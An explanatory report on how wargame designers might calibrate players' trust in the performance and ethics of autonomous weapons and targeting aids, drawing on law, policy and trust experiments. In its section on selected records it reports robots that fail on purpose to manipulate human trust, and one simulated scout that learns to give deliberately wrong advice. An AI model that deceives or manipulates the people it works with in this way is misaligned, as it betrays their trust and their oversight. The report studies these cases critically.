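# Calibrating wargame players' trust in autonomous weapons and decision aids

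## What it means to calibrate a player's trust in a weapon's ethics

In a military wargame, players make decisions in a simulated conflict and face the consequences, while others design the game, run it and judge the results. Suppose a player commands a brigade's artillery, and software reports that three trucks have stopped beside a grain store. It classifies them as rocket launchers, estimates that a strike would cause little civilian harm, and recommends firing within four minutes. The player can accept the recommendation, refuse it, or spend two of the four minutes checking it by sending a drone over or opening the data behind the estimate. The game's designers know whether the trucks are launchers or belong to farmers, but the player does not.

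Calibrating the player's trust means matching it to how trustworthy the software is for this particular task. People can measure how well a system aims a gun by firing it at a range, but they can't test how well it judges whether a strike is lawful until somebody decides what the right answer is.

### Weapons, decision aids and the law

The software in the example is a decision aid, which informs or recommends a decision that a person still makes. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human action, so the person who activated it may not know precisely what it will strike, or when and where, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) describes two other kinds of weapon. A semi-autonomous weapon, such as a "fire and forget" missile, engages only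 targets that an operator has selected. A human-supervised weapon selects its own targets while an operator watches and can stop it. People constantly confuse these terms, as Just Security's *The Pentagon’s autonomous weapons definitions don’t need an overhaul* repeatedly points out.

These differences change when a player's trust has an effect. A player with a decision aid has to trust or doubt it at every recommendation. A player with an autonomous weapon makes most of the choice at activation, by setting the area, the hours and the type of target, and then has to accept the results. A player supervising a weapon has to decide how closely to watch it and when to step in.

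Keeping a person in charge of the final decision does not solve the problem. The Ukrainian researcher Anna Mysyshyn told a US congressional commission that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," according to Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026). She said that AI had compressed some decisions in Ukraine from hours to minutes, and that the person who formally decides often lacks the information or the time to challenge the system. It is hard to establish how much militaries already rely on such aids. The Washington Post reported that US forces used a chatbot to identify nearly a thousand targets on the first day of the 2026 war with Iran. In November, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, played down the role of AI, saying that targeting still relies more on intelligence reports, satellite imagery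 and other human-led work. Hindustan Times' *U.S. Was Unprepared for Drone Warfare, Pentagon’s Emil Michael Says* also describes a US strike in Iran that hit a girls' school and killed more than 100 people. An AI targeting system had played a part in planning the strike. The US has not released its findings, so it is not yet publicly known whether the system's output contributed to the mistake.

What would it be for such a system to have good ethics? For the purposes of a wargame the answer is fairly narrow. A system's ethical capability is how well its actions or advice comply with the law of armed conflict, with the rules of engagement (the orders that state when a force may fire) and with the commander's stated limits. The law supplies most of the content through three duties:

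- Distinction: attack only military targets, never civilians.
- Proportionality: do not attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive relative to the military advantage expected.
- Precaution: take feasible steps to spare civilians, which can include checking the target again.

Distinction often depends on a fact that a designer can write into the game, such as whether the trucks are launchers. Proportionality is harder to score because it requires weighing civilian harm against military advantage, which are unlike things, based on what the attacker could reasonably have expected beforehand. A strike may have been lawful or unlawful whether or not it killed anyone, so the simulated death toll is the wrong measure of an aid's advice. Anews reports that the UN human rights office doubts machines can make the complex assessments the law requires.

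The main US policy is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service reads this to mean that people must be involved in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, which does not require manual control, and that "appropriate" can differ between weapons and settings. The people who authorise, direct or operate the weapon must follow the law of war and the rules of engagement, so a player who accepts bad advice from software is still responsible for the decision.

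Two other provisions come close to requiring calibration. The interface must be readily understandable to trained operators and give them transparent feedback on the system's status. Training must let operators and commanders understand the "functioning, capabilities, and limitations" of the system's autonomy in realistic conditions, and a wargame is an obvious place for that training. But neither provision includes a test of whether operators trust the system to the right degree. The directive also excludes systems that are not weapons, which on a plain reading leaves out aids that only advise. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues for closing that gap by treating the whole kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system.

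The directive is due for replacement. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, gave the secretary of defense 90 days, until 3 September, to update it and ordered a review every year after that. A week later Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the secretary, worried that a rapid rewrite might shorten testing or reduce human judgement over the use of force. The new version had still not appeared by the end of September, according to RTVI's *«Смерть от тысячи порезов»* ("Death by a thousand cuts"), a Russian-language summary of Washington Post reporting. News coverage up to early December shows no reissue either. There may still have been one, but the 2023 text is the one to work from. Its wording needs some care because even recent summaries quote the older definitions, which refer to a "human operator", while the 2023 text, as quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development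 fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), has only "an operator".

No dedicated treaty sets out the details. In November 2026 the parties to the UN convention on conventional weapons agreed to continue talks for another two years. RTVI reports that American and Russian diplomats had earlier removed a requirement from the draft rules that a person verify AI-selected targets before a strike. The player's option to check the trucks therefore rests on the general duty of precaution and on whatever the commander has ordered.

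### Trust, reliance and the two kinds of trust

Most research on this subject starts from John Lee and Katrina See's *Trust in Automation* (2004), a review of why people use automated systems badly. They defined trust as the attitude that an agent will help achieve a person's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. A player has no need to trust the aid if they already know what is in the trucks or have nothing to lose if the aid is wrong.

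Lee and See distinguished trust from reliance, which is what a person does with a system: accepting its advice, checking it or rejecting it. Trust guides reliance but does not determine it. A player who distrusts the aid may accept its advice anyway because time has run out or six other messages are waiting. Another may trust it and still refuse because the commander has forbidden strikes near food stores. An observer who sees only the button press cannot tell whether the player acted on trust, distrust or something else. Reliance also affects trust, because people learn what a system can do largely by relying on it. A player who rejects all the aid's advice in the first hour therefore misses much of the evidence that might have changed their mind.

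Over-trust is trusting a system more than its capability warrants, and under-trust is trusting it less. Automation bias is the narrower tendency to act on a machine's output, or its lack of output, despite contrary evidence. A player who fires on a convoy because the aid raised no warning, despite having a report of refugees on the same road, shows the bias as clearly as one who follows a bad recommendation.

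Lee and See define calibration as the match between a person's trust and a system's capabilities. In machine learning, the term usually means the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. Lee and See also define resolution and specificity, which can be poor even when trust matches capability overall. Resolution is how finely a person's trust varies with the system's capability. If an aid is excellent at one job and poor at another, trust should differ by a similar amount. Specificity is whether a person's trust applies to a particular function at a particular moment rather than to the system as a whole. For example, an aid might identify armoured vehicles well in open desert and badly in a market town. A player with one general level of trust in it will trust it too much or too little in at least one of those places, even if that level matches the aid's average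 performance.

All of this could apply to an autopilot. Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman, in *A Multidimensional Conception and Measure of Human-Robot Trust* (2021), argued that people trust robots in more than one way, and they separated four facets. Two of them, reliable and capable, make up performance trust. The other two, sincere and ethical, make up moral trust. In the artillery example they come apart like this:

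| Facet | Kind of trust | What the player would be counting on |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable | Performance | The aid works as well on the fortieth message as on the first |
| Capable | Performance | The aid can tell a rocket launcher from a farm truck |
| Sincere | Moral | The aid, or whoever built it, does not hide doubts or shade the estimate of civilian harm |
| Ethical | Moral | The advice gives civilian lives the weight that the law and the commander require |

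A player can have either performance trust or moral trust in an aid without having the other. If the aid finds launchers very well but its designers have set the threshold for acceptable civilian deaths far too high, the player has good grounds for high performance trust but not for high moral trust. The danger is that a long run of correct identifications leaves the player feeling that the threshold for civilian deaths must be sound as well.

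The line between performance trust and moral trust is less clear than the table suggests. Ethical capability, as defined above, is how well a system complies with rules, and compliance has a success rate like any other skill. A player who thinks "this aid has judged lawfulness correctly in most of the cases I have seen" is arguably expressing performance trust about an ethical task. Moral trust adds the expectation that the system, or the people behind it, will keep to the right limits in cases outside that record, when the situation is new or when breaking those limits would be convenient. People disagree about whether it is sensible to expect this of software. The distinction is still useful because an experiment that only asks soldiers whether a system is dependable measures just performance trust, the top half of the table.

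### Counting the two errors

If trust is an attitude, researchers cannot observe it directly in a game, but they can record reliance, mainly with two measures. Over-reliance is the share of the aid's wrong recommendations that the player accepts, and under-reliance is the share of its right recommendations that the player rejects. Both measures score the final decision, so a player who checks a recommendation before accepting it still counts as accepting it. Both also require knowing which recommendations are right, and one reason to use a game is that its designers can settle this beforehand.

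Take an aid that recommends a strike in each of 100 cases and is right in 80 of them. The player accepts 80 recommendations. At first sight this looks like excellent calibration, because the player relies on the aid exactly as often as the aid deserves. The breakdown is less flattering:

| | Aid right | Aid wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player accepts | 62 | 18 | 80 |
| Player rejects | 18 | 2 | 20 |
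| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The player approved 18 of the 20 bad strikes, an over-reliance rate of 90%, and turned down 18 of the 80 good ones, an under-reliance rate of 22.5%.

The two error counts are both 18 because the player accepted as many recommendations as the aid got right. Whenever that happens, every wrong recommendation accepted is matched by a right one rejected. The acceptance rate doesn't determine how many errors of each kind there are. With 80 acceptances, the player could make anywhere from 0 to 20 of each, so over-reliance could be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

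To compare this player with others, we can count a final decision as correct if the player accepts a right recommendation or rejects a wrong one.

| Player | Over-reliance | Under-reliance | Correct decisions out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 100% | 0% | 80 |
| Accepts 80 and tells every case apart | 0% | 0% | 100 |
| Accepts 80 at random (on average) | 80% | 20% | 68 |
| The player in the example | 90% | 22.5% | 64 |
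| Rejects everything | 0% | 100% | 20 |

The player in the example does worse than someone choosing at random, and much worse than someone who always accepts the aid's recommendations. The player accepts 77.5% of the right recommendations and 90% of the wrong ones, and so is more likely to reject a recommendation when it is right.

A general warning to trust the aid less would not help. Suppose the warning leads the player to accept half as many recommendations of each kind, 31 right ones and 9 wrong ones. Over-reliance falls to 45%, but under-reliance rises to 61.25%, and correct decisions drop from 64 to 42. Raising or lowering trust overall reduces one error but increases the other. To reduce both, the player must tell good recommendations from bad ones, which is the idea behind Lee and See's resolution and specificity.

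Players may find it hard to calibrate this trust through experience. Joseph Chapa, a former officer and scholar of military ethics, told the commission that relatively small changes in a statistical AI's inputs can produce substantially different outputs, according to Military Times. If so, an aid may produce different outputs for two cases that look alike to the player, making experience with one a poor guide to the other.

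Counting correct decisions also weights every mistake equally, which no commander would do. Accepting a wrong recommendation here means an unlawful strike, while rejecting a right one means a launcher survives and perhaps fires on the player's own troops. How many surviving launchers a force should tolerate to avoid one unlawful strike is a question about values that can't be settled by a calibration formula. If the aid sometimes advises holding fire, wrongly rejecting that advice can also lead to an unlawful strike, so a game with both kinds of advice should score them separately. The game also needs enough wrong recommendations to measure over-reliance, because with only two in a session, the rate can only be 0%, 50% or 100%.

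### Where the problem came from

The US Air Force funded research on trust calibration well before it linked the subject to ethics. In 2016 it gave the contractor SRA International $7.5 million to study trust between operators and autonomous systems, according to Defense One's *Air Force explores trust issues among human-robot teams* (2016). The work on ethics seems to date from a 2021 Air Force small-business award. Its abstract, listed by Inknowvation, proposes a method and an AI-based system for "calibrating operator trust in the ethical behavior of lethal robots". The listing omits the firm's name and the award amount, and both remain unconfirmed.

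The applicants said the project would go beyond their earlier work on trust in the technical capabilities of automated systems, which went back to a 2007 paper by Ewart de Visser and colleagues. They planned three phases. In the first, they would review the literature on the ethics of lethal robots and look for an Air Force customer to help refine the approach. In the second, they would build a prototype and try it in a proof-of-concept demonstration. In the third, they would adapt it for the Air Force and other services and start selling it. The abstract reports no results, and it concerns the operators of lethal robots and does not mention wargame players.

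## The view that players should see the machine succeed and fail

People learn how far to trust a machine largely by watching how well it does. A player who has seen the artillery aid identify ten launchers correctly will probably accept its eleventh recommendation, while one who has just seen it mistake a tractor for a launcher will probably send the drone to check. The game's designers decide what players see, so they could calibrate trust by showing enough successes and failures that players come to trust the machine as much as its reliability warrants.

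Nagy (2022), a research engineer for the US Navy, argued in *Two Gaps That Need to be Filled in Order to Trust AI* that software recommending courses of action in battle must earn trust as people do, by doing well in many realistic simulated battles before anyone relies on it in a real one. He doesn't think explanations are enough, because battles are complicated and opponents do unexpected things. Under his plan, the software would learn tactics from wargames and then correct what it had learned using live tests of equipment. Most of this is about making the software better, but players can still expect too much or too little of good software.

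### NATO's harbour experiment

With its *Request for Innovative Participation* (2020), NATO asked companies and universities how to improve operators' trust in autonomous systems. To test ideas from such challenges quickly, it developed a kind of wargame called the Disruptive Technology Experiment, or DTEX. Mansfield, Caamaño and colleagues (2022), in *Building Trust in Autonomous Systems*, describe a version built to study trust, which runs as follows:

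1. Before learning what the event is about, players fill in a survey on how far they already trust autonomous systems.
2. The organisers describe the scenario. Underwater robots are surveying a harbour after reports of suspicious behaviour by a terrorist organisation. Keeping the harbour closed costs money and could disrupt a peacekeeping operation.
3. In a baseline round, simulators run the survey with present-day equipment and show the players what the robots found. The organisers then ask whether the players trust the results enough to reopen the harbour.
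4. The players sort through more than 60 cards, each describing a possible future technology. They discard many on first impressions, discuss the rest and settle on a combination of three.
5. The simulators replay the survey with those three technologies added, which changes the amount and quality of the data. The players decide about the harbour again and complete another trust survey.
6. The players choose a new combination, using what they have learned, and the simulators replay the survey once more.

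The harbour question matters because it gives players something to lose. Without that, Mansfield and colleagues warn, "players will just play with interesting things".

Mansfield and colleagues also suggest investigating whether the baseline round could be used to correct players' trust, though they did not test this. If a team trusted the robots more than average, the organisers could show it results in which the robots did badly. A sceptical team would see results in which the robots did very well.

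A simple model shows why seeing the machine both succeed and fail might help calibrate players' trust. Suppose a team's trust is the success rate it expects, s/(s + f), where s and f are the successes and failures it has in mind, including those from earlier experience. *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction* (Guo, Shi and Yang, 2021) uses a model of this form but lets failures count for more than successes. Say the robots are right 75% of the time. A sceptical team starts with 5 successes and 5 failures in mind, and a trusting team with 19 successes and 1 failure.

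| Team | Starting trust | After 10 selected results | After 40 typical results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | 50% | 75% (sees 10 successes) | 70% (sees 30 successes) |
| Trusting | 95% | 77% (sees 4 successes) | 82% (sees 30 successes) |

Ten selected results bring both teams' trust close to the right level. An honest record moves it in the same direction but takes longer, and an afternoon game may be too short for 40 surveys of a harbour.

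In the example the organisers know that the right level is 75%, but Mansfield and colleagues compare each team with the average team. If most teams trust the robots too much, correcting them towards the average leaves them all over-trusting. Giving every team the same starting point isn't calibration, but it makes sense for the experiment's main purpose, which was to find out which technologies change trust.

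Selected results also don't help players develop specificity, Lee and See's term for trust that fits a particular function and moment. A team might finish the baseline round with the right overall level of trust without learning that the robots do worse in murky water. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) applies the same standard to explanations of AI decisions.

NATO tried out the experiment in June 2021 with a single team of two players, fewer technology cards than planned and a simpler simulation. One player was an expert on autonomous systems and the other was fairly new to them. The organisers asked the team to rate its trust with a single whole number, and the players could not always agree on one. A shared score is a problem for the proposed correction because it could hide one player who trusts the robots too much and another who trusts them too little. Mansfield and colleagues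 suggest letting players answer separately in future. The trial showed that people could follow and take part in the event, but it could not show that the event calibrates trust. The robots carried no weapons, so no questions about the ethics of a strike came up.

The Maritime Unmanned Systems Trust Game, a larger NATO wargame on a related subject, didn't use a record. Its 30 players decided whether to send crewed ships, unmanned vessels or a mixture to watch for a threat at sea, and they judged the vessels from cards listing their speed, endurance and detection range. De Rosa and Strode, who describe the game in *Games to support disruptive technology adoption* (2022), wanted to know which factors players thought important to trust. They say explicitly that the game was not meant to measure trust itself.

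### Good and bad advice in two drone experiments

Two experiments led by researchers at CAE USA, a defence training company, provide better evidence on how people respond to a mixed record. In the first, 28 people directed search-and-rescue drones over a simulated Houston after a tornado (Hartzler, Scielzo and colleagues, 2023, *Effects of Trust Calibration on Human-Machine Team Performance in Operational Environments*). Eleven had served in the military and five had experience operating drones.

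Each participant flew four 12-minute missions in a two-by-two design. In each mission, they had either four drones over a small area or eight over a larger one, and the advice began as either good or poor. It then switched between good and poor every three minutes, and nobody warned the participants. Good advice was a clear route from a drone carrying supplies to a survivor who needed them. Poor advice might send the drone outside the search area or through smoke.

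While they worked, participants pressed keys to rate their trust in the advice from 1 to 5, a measure the researchers call the Continuous Online Numerical Score. A prompt flashed 30 seconds after each rating, and a researcher reminded anyone who ignored it for a minute. Participants ignored it often enough that the researchers worried about the extra work the reminders caused.

Participants looked at 81% of the 841 sets of recommendations before deciding. When they looked, they accepted good advice much more often than poor advice (means of 0.71 and 0.26), although only 15 of them said afterwards they had noticed a difference in quality. They accepted advice unread more often when their trust scores were high, as the researchers had predicted, but there were only 23 such cases.

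The quality of the advice in a mission's first three minutes affected how participants responded to advice well after that. Participants accepted more good advice throughout a mission if it began with good advice (means of 0.68 versus 0.25), and rejected more good advice if it began with poor advice (2.68 versus 2.05).

Despite the paper's title, Hartzler and colleagues did not try to correct participants' trust. They also found no meaningful correlation between trust and performance, perhaps because participants had enough time to check almost everything. A flaw in the simulation may also have made the results harder to interpret. When an operator accepted a suggested route, the drone first flew back to where it had been when the software made the suggestion, so even good advice could be a nuisance.

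In *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, Scielzo and Lin (2025) used the trust score in a combat setting. Fourteen military pilots and 14 people with little or no flying experience used an F-16 simulator to direct four combat drones against enemy air defences. In each mission they had to work out which of five contacts were real targets and which were decoys. The drones' combined sensors produced a confidence score for each contact. Under the rules of engagement, participants were to treat a score above 80% as a recommendation to attack. They could check the score by opening the data from individual drones. After each decision, they received a report on whether they had been right.

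This was also a two-by-two design, varying the accuracy of the scores and whether participants had to avoid hostile fishing boats. The scores were accurate throughout one mission and inaccurate throughout another, and in the remaining two their accuracy changed partway. Average trust was 3.82 out of 5 in the missions that were accurate or began that way, and 2.37 in the missions that were inaccurate or began that way. (Scielzo and Lin's design table and their results give different schedules for two of the missions, so it isn't certain exactly when the accuracy changed.)

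When accuracy changed during a mission, trust did not change significantly. People who had seen good advice early on kept trusting the system after it became less accurate, and people who had seen bad advice stayed wary after it improved. But a new mission seemed to reset their trust. Scielzo and Lin think this may be because the system was so unpredictable from one mission to the next.

This complicates NATO's proposed correction, which would stage the results of one round to change trust in the next. If trust resets between rounds, the effect of the staging may have worn off by then. If it doesn't reset, players may go on trusting or doubting the robots because of the staged results, whatever they see later. Neither experiment shows which would happen over a longer game, or whether trust formed in play lasts beyond it. Neither was a wargame in the usual sense, because each participant worked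 alone and no opposing player responded to their decisions.

### Changing the machine when trust drifts

Scielzo and Lin ultimately want an adaptive interface that would track a pilot's trust during a mission and change what it displays when trust drifts too high or too low, but they have not tested one. The US company Aptima has gone further in adjusting the machine itself. Under a $1 million contract linked to the US Air Force, it developed TRUST'M, which models how much an intelligence analyst trusts a software assistant, compares that with the assistant's competence, and predicts what the assistant should do differently to close the gap. Aptima's announcement describes what the system will do "when fully instantiated" and gives no results.

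The method has worked outside the military. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2025) had laypeople answer science questions and doctors diagnose cases, 30 per person, with help from a simulated AI. After each one, participants learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. Their trust strongly affected their decisions. When doctors initially disagreed with the AI, they switched to its wrong diagnosis 26% of the time if their trust was high and 8% if it was not. They rejected its correct diagnoses 68% of the time if their trust was low and 40% if it was not.

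Srinivasan and Thomason then had the AI add an explanation supporting its answer when a participant's trust rating fell below 5, and reasons why the answer might be wrong when the rating rose above 8. The supporting explanations reduced under-reliance by 13–31% at moments of low trust, and the counter-explanations reduced over-reliance by 10–23% at moments of high trust. Participants' final decisions also became more accurate, so reducing one kind of error did not have to mean more of the other. Showing the same explanations all the time helped less and sometimes did harm.

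This method is more promising than a staged record because it gives people a reason to look harder at the case in front of them. A wargame could copy it fairly easily. A player who trusted the artillery aid completely would see, next to its recommendation, the reasons to think the trucks belonged to farmers. But the method needs frequent trust ratings, and Srinivasan and Thomason could not infer trust accurately enough from people's behaviour alone. A continuous score like the one in the drone experiments might provide these ratings, if players remember to update it.

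The other half of the comparison, how far the machine deserves trust, is harder still. Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, built a chatbot that calculates a trust gap as it runs:

gap = estimated human trust − estimated machine trustworthiness

Both estimates lie between 0 and 1. For example, if the user's trust is 0.8 and the machine's trustworthiness is 0.55, the gap of 0.25 exceeds a threshold of 0.2, so the system would diagnose over-trust and issue a warning. Ding and colleagues ran the system for 15 sessions on tasks in hiring, finance and law. The estimate of trustworthiness started from a general benchmark rather than from evidence about the task, as it should have. The system was also supposed to react more readily when the stakes were higher, but it did not. Its rules prescribed explanations for over-trust, although corrections had narrowed the gap in all six cases observed.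 About 85% of the estimate of human trust came from whether the user accepted the system's outputs, which measures reliance more than trust.

### Does a selected record manipulate players?

Some robotics researchers have designed machines that deliberately manage people's trust. In *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018), Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues modelled a robot that clears a table while a person decides whether to let it pick up each object or to step in. The team gains 3 points if the robot moves a wine glass safely, loses 9 if it breaks the glass, and gets nothing if the person steps in. If the robot succeeds with probability p, letting it try is worth 3p − 9(1 − p) = 12p − 9 points on average, so the person should allow it only if p is above 75%.

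If the robot is likely to break the glass and the person trusts it too much, the robot's best plan can be to deliberately fail to pick up a plastic bottle. This forgoes only 1 point and prompts the person to step in before the robot reaches the glass. In the main trials, with 201 people online and 20 working with a real robot, the robot always succeeded. The deliberate failures came from a later extension of the model.

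In *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust* (2019), a robot helped people balance a pendulum and sometimes unbalanced it on purpose so that they would take over. They became more involved, but the pendulum spent less time upright.

Guo and colleagues found a case where this kind of planning leads to deception. They simulated a robot that scouts buildings and advises a human teammate on whether to put on heavy protective gear. In one version, the simulated human tends to do the opposite of what a distrusted robot advises. At 20% trust, the human wears the gear 20% of the time when the robot recommends it and 80% of the time when the robot advises against it, so the robot learns to give the wrong advice. They corrected this by rewarding the robot for gaining trust, especially early on. They warned that manipulation might help with the task for a while but eventually lead people to abandon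 the robot.

Showing players selected records is a problem even if nobody minds the deception, which is presumably well meant and can be revealed afterwards. According to *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026), automation researchers consider trust calibrated when the system's trustworthiness causes it. In the harbour example, the organisers' choices caused it. Even if the robots were right only half the time, the organisers could have shown the sceptical team ten successes and the trusting team four, and both teams would have ended up with the same levels of trust as they did. Their trust matched the robots' performance only because the organisers already knew how often the robots were right.

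Designers can avoid much of this by choosing the conditions without altering the results. They could run the real software on easy and hard cases and tell players which conditions each case involved. Players would then learn something true about where the machine works, which they need to tell good advice from bad.

Game designers may still have to add failures. Suppose an artillery aid recommends an unlawful strike once in every 200 recommendations. A player who sees 20 typical recommendations has about a 90% chance of seeing no unlawful ones (0.995²⁰ ≈ 0.90) and could reasonably conclude that the aid never makes them. Including a few shows players what such a failure looks like but makes it seem far too common. The remedy is to tell players that the game contains more failures than they should expect in real use, and to give the real rate if it is known.

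### What a record of competence leaves out

None of these experiments involved a machine's ethics. Srinivasan and Thomason say they studied only performance trust, and Chen and colleagues assumed people would not expect the robot to deceive them, so trust would depend mainly on its perceived ability. Scielzo and Lin's experiment came closest, because telling targets from decoys is part of deciding what to attack. But attacking a decoy wastes a missile and does not kill a farmer, as attacking a farm truck might. Players cannot learn from a system's skill at spotting decoys how much civilian harm it treats as acceptable.

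For distinction, designers could probably stage a record of ethical successes and failures instead. After each strike, a report could tell the player whether the trucks were launchers, much as Scielzo and Lin's participants learned whether a contact was a decoy. For proportionality, a lawyer or umpire would have to judge each case, so the player would learn how often the aid agrees with that person. A player who thinks the umpire is too strict or too lax would have little reason to change their mind about the aid. Designers could also skip the record and show an ethical score with its reasons before each decision, but somebody would still have to choose the standard behind the score.

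Even a long and fair record covers only the situations someone thought to include in the game. Nagy notes that AI aids for battle have failed catastrophically when given information outside the range they were built for, and he recommends more wargaming and testing before deployment. That seems right for trust in a machine's competence. But moral trust is largely about how the machine will behave in cases outside the record, and a player can't infer that from a run of correctly identified launchers.

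## The view that players should be given an ethical score and its reasons

Perceptronics Solutions, a company that does research for the US military, has proposed a more direct way to show players a machine's ethics than a record of its past decisions. Its software gives a proposed strike an ethical score before the player decides, and shows which facts raised or lowered the score most. Players could then see whether they agree with the reasons for that score.

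The company's team set out the method in *Supporting Ethical Decision-Making for Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (*Journal of Military Ethics*, 2024). Gershon Weltman and four colleagues had described the approach earlier in *Calibration of Ethical Trust for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (CETLAWS, 2023). Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues cite the 2023 paper among work on whether soldiers trust automation in *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), an overview of US Army research. Perceptronics was probably also the unnamed firm that received a 2021 Air Force award for calibrating trust in lethal robots. In the abstract listed by Inknowvation, the applicants call Ewart de Visser a former employee, and he published regularly with Perceptronics staff between 2007 and 2013.

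### Why people might need the help

The Perceptronics team argues that, for the foreseeable future, people will plan missions for autonomous weapons, supervise them and decide how to use them. But people can't take in enough information, or process it fast enough, to make prompt ethical decisions during a fight, so they will need trustworthy AI to support them. In the artillery example, the player has four minutes to consider whether the trucks are launchers, who might be inside the grain store, what the rockets could hit if they survive, whether a smaller weapon would do, and what the commander has forbidden.

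The claim that people do this badly has good support. Heller (2023), in a Harvard law journal, attacks critics who compare autonomous weapons with an idealised soldier who sees accurately, reasons well and never acts out of fear or anger. He argues that decades of psychological research show that bias, emotion and physical limits badly distort real decisions, especially in combat.

Similar worries led some researchers to conclude that software should advise soldiers, which need not mean replacing them. *Toward Modeling and Automating Ethical Decision Making* describes an earlier tool for commanders, the Metric of Evil, which computes the "relative evil" of pairs of military actions. Such a ranking can favour one of two unlawful actions, so a commander would still need a minimum standard. In *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Devitt (2020) proposed using Bayesian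 reasoning, the mathematics of revising beliefs in light of evidence, to justify action under uncertainty. Devitt wanted to make states' legal reviews of new weapons more systematic. The Perceptronics team applies the same mathematics to individual strikes.

None of this shows that software would do better than a person whose judgment is distorted. Couch and Miller (2025) accept that AI may reduce errors caused by bias or limited processing power in *Ethical Human-AI Agent Interface Considerations*, a presentation from the US Air Force Institute of Technology. They add that AI often responds to a limited set of factors, whose importance can change with the context.

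They also point out that a person can't take a full part in a decision and have the AI speed up that same decision. If the player has no time to weigh the factors, they may have no time to check how the software weighed them either. Couch and Miller's compromise is to have the person only supervise lower-level work, such as combining sensor data, and take a full part in the final decision. A wargame can avoid the problem more easily, because its designers can stop the clock while players argue about the score. That may be one reason to start with wargames, which the Perceptronics team names as the immediate application. The team also wants to use the model to train operators, and thinks that forces may eventually use it in real operations.

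### How the model works

The design has four parts:

- People set ethical preferences and thresholds beforehand, in line with the laws of war and the tactical situation.
- The model analyses a proposed strike and produces a numerical score and a recommendation to strike or not.
- The interface highlights the factors that contributed to the recommendation, so that a person can evaluate them.
- The model recommends actions that would reduce the uncertainty, such as gathering more information.

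The score can be interpreted in two ways. *Cadets work with software using Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Bartelt, 2026), an article from the US military academy at West Point, reports that an ethics course there is testing training software that uses the model. Bartelt describes the score as the model's confidence that an action complies with the law, but a cadet who helped develop the software told Bartelt that it reflects how closely the action adheres to the law's principles. After the model scores an action, a sensitivity analysis identifies the facts of the situation that most influence the score.

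To decide how far to rely on an ethical score, players need to know whether it measures the model's confidence that a strike is lawful or the strike's adherence to the law. If a score of 0.9 means confidence, about one in ten strikes with that score should turn out to be unlawful, provided the model's confidence is accurate. If it means adherence, the strike complies with most of what the law requires, or complies fairly well, and players can't infer that failure rate from the score.

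On either reading, a score could help where a general record of success can't, because it changes from one strike to the next. A player can then rely on the aid more in the desert than in the market town, as Lee and See's resolution and specificity require. But the player also has to trust the scoring software, and it is unclear whether anyone can validate its scores.

In the abstract of the 2024 article, the team describes initial trials of both the model and the interface as successful but gives no number of participants and no results. "Successful" could mean, for example, that the scores matched experts' opinions or that users found the screen easy to understand. Neither would show that players with the score accept fewer bad recommendations and more good ones than players without it.

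### A worked score

The three trucks can show how this kind of score works. The numbers are illustrative and do not come from the Perceptronics model. Suppose the aid initially estimates a 0.60 probability that the trucks are launchers, and therefore a lawful target, and the commander has set a threshold of 0.95.

The arithmetic is easiest with odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. Each new piece of evidence multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the evidence would be if the trucks were launchers than if they belonged to farmers.

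1. At the start, the odds are 0.60 / 0.40 = 1.5.
2. A drone image shows long tubes on the trucks. Farm trucks sometimes carry irrigation pipe, but launchers produce an image like this four times as often. The odds become 1.5 × 4 = 6, a probability of 6/7, or 0.857. This is below the threshold, so the aid advises another look.
3. Radar data trace recent rocket fire to the same field, which is independent evidence with a likelihood ratio of 5. The odds become 6 × 5 = 30, a probability of 30/31, or 0.968. The score now clears the threshold.

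An aid can also calculate beforehand which second look is worth the time. After the drone image, raising the probability to 0.95 requires evidence with a likelihood ratio of at least 19/6, or about 3.2. Suppose the player could telephone a local police post whose reports have a ratio of 2. Even if the police confirmed that the trucks were launchers, the probability would rise only to 0.923, so the call alone would not be enough.

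The radar search is more useful. Suppose it would find rocket fire 90% of the time if the trucks were launchers and 18% of the time if they were not, perhaps because another unit had fired from nearby. The aid can calculate that the search has about an 80% chance of finding fire, which would raise the probability that the trucks are launchers to 0.968, and about a 20% chance of finding none, which would lower it to 0.42. A player who sees those figures knows that the search could count against the strike.

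The final score is less secure than its three decimal places suggest. Changing one assumption at a time gives the following:

| Change | Probability that the target is lawful | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.968 | Threshold cleared |
| The drone image has a ratio of 2, not 4 | 0.9375 | Look again |
| The starting probability is 0.45, not 0.60 | 0.942 | Look again |
| The second report only repeats the first | 0.857 | Look again |
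| The commander's threshold is 0.97, not 0.95 | 0.968 | Look again |

Somebody has to estimate the ratio of 4 for the drone image, and in a war against a new enemy they may have little evidence to use. If the true ratio is 2, the recommendation reverses. A good display would warn the player that the recommendation depends on this estimate. The player might then ask how often local farmers carry pipe, which is a more useful question than whether to trust the aid in general.

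The row about the repeated report matters in practice because multiplying the ratios is valid only if the second piece of evidence adds something new. If the supposed radar finding was actually an analyst's description of the same drone image, the aid has counted one piece of evidence twice.

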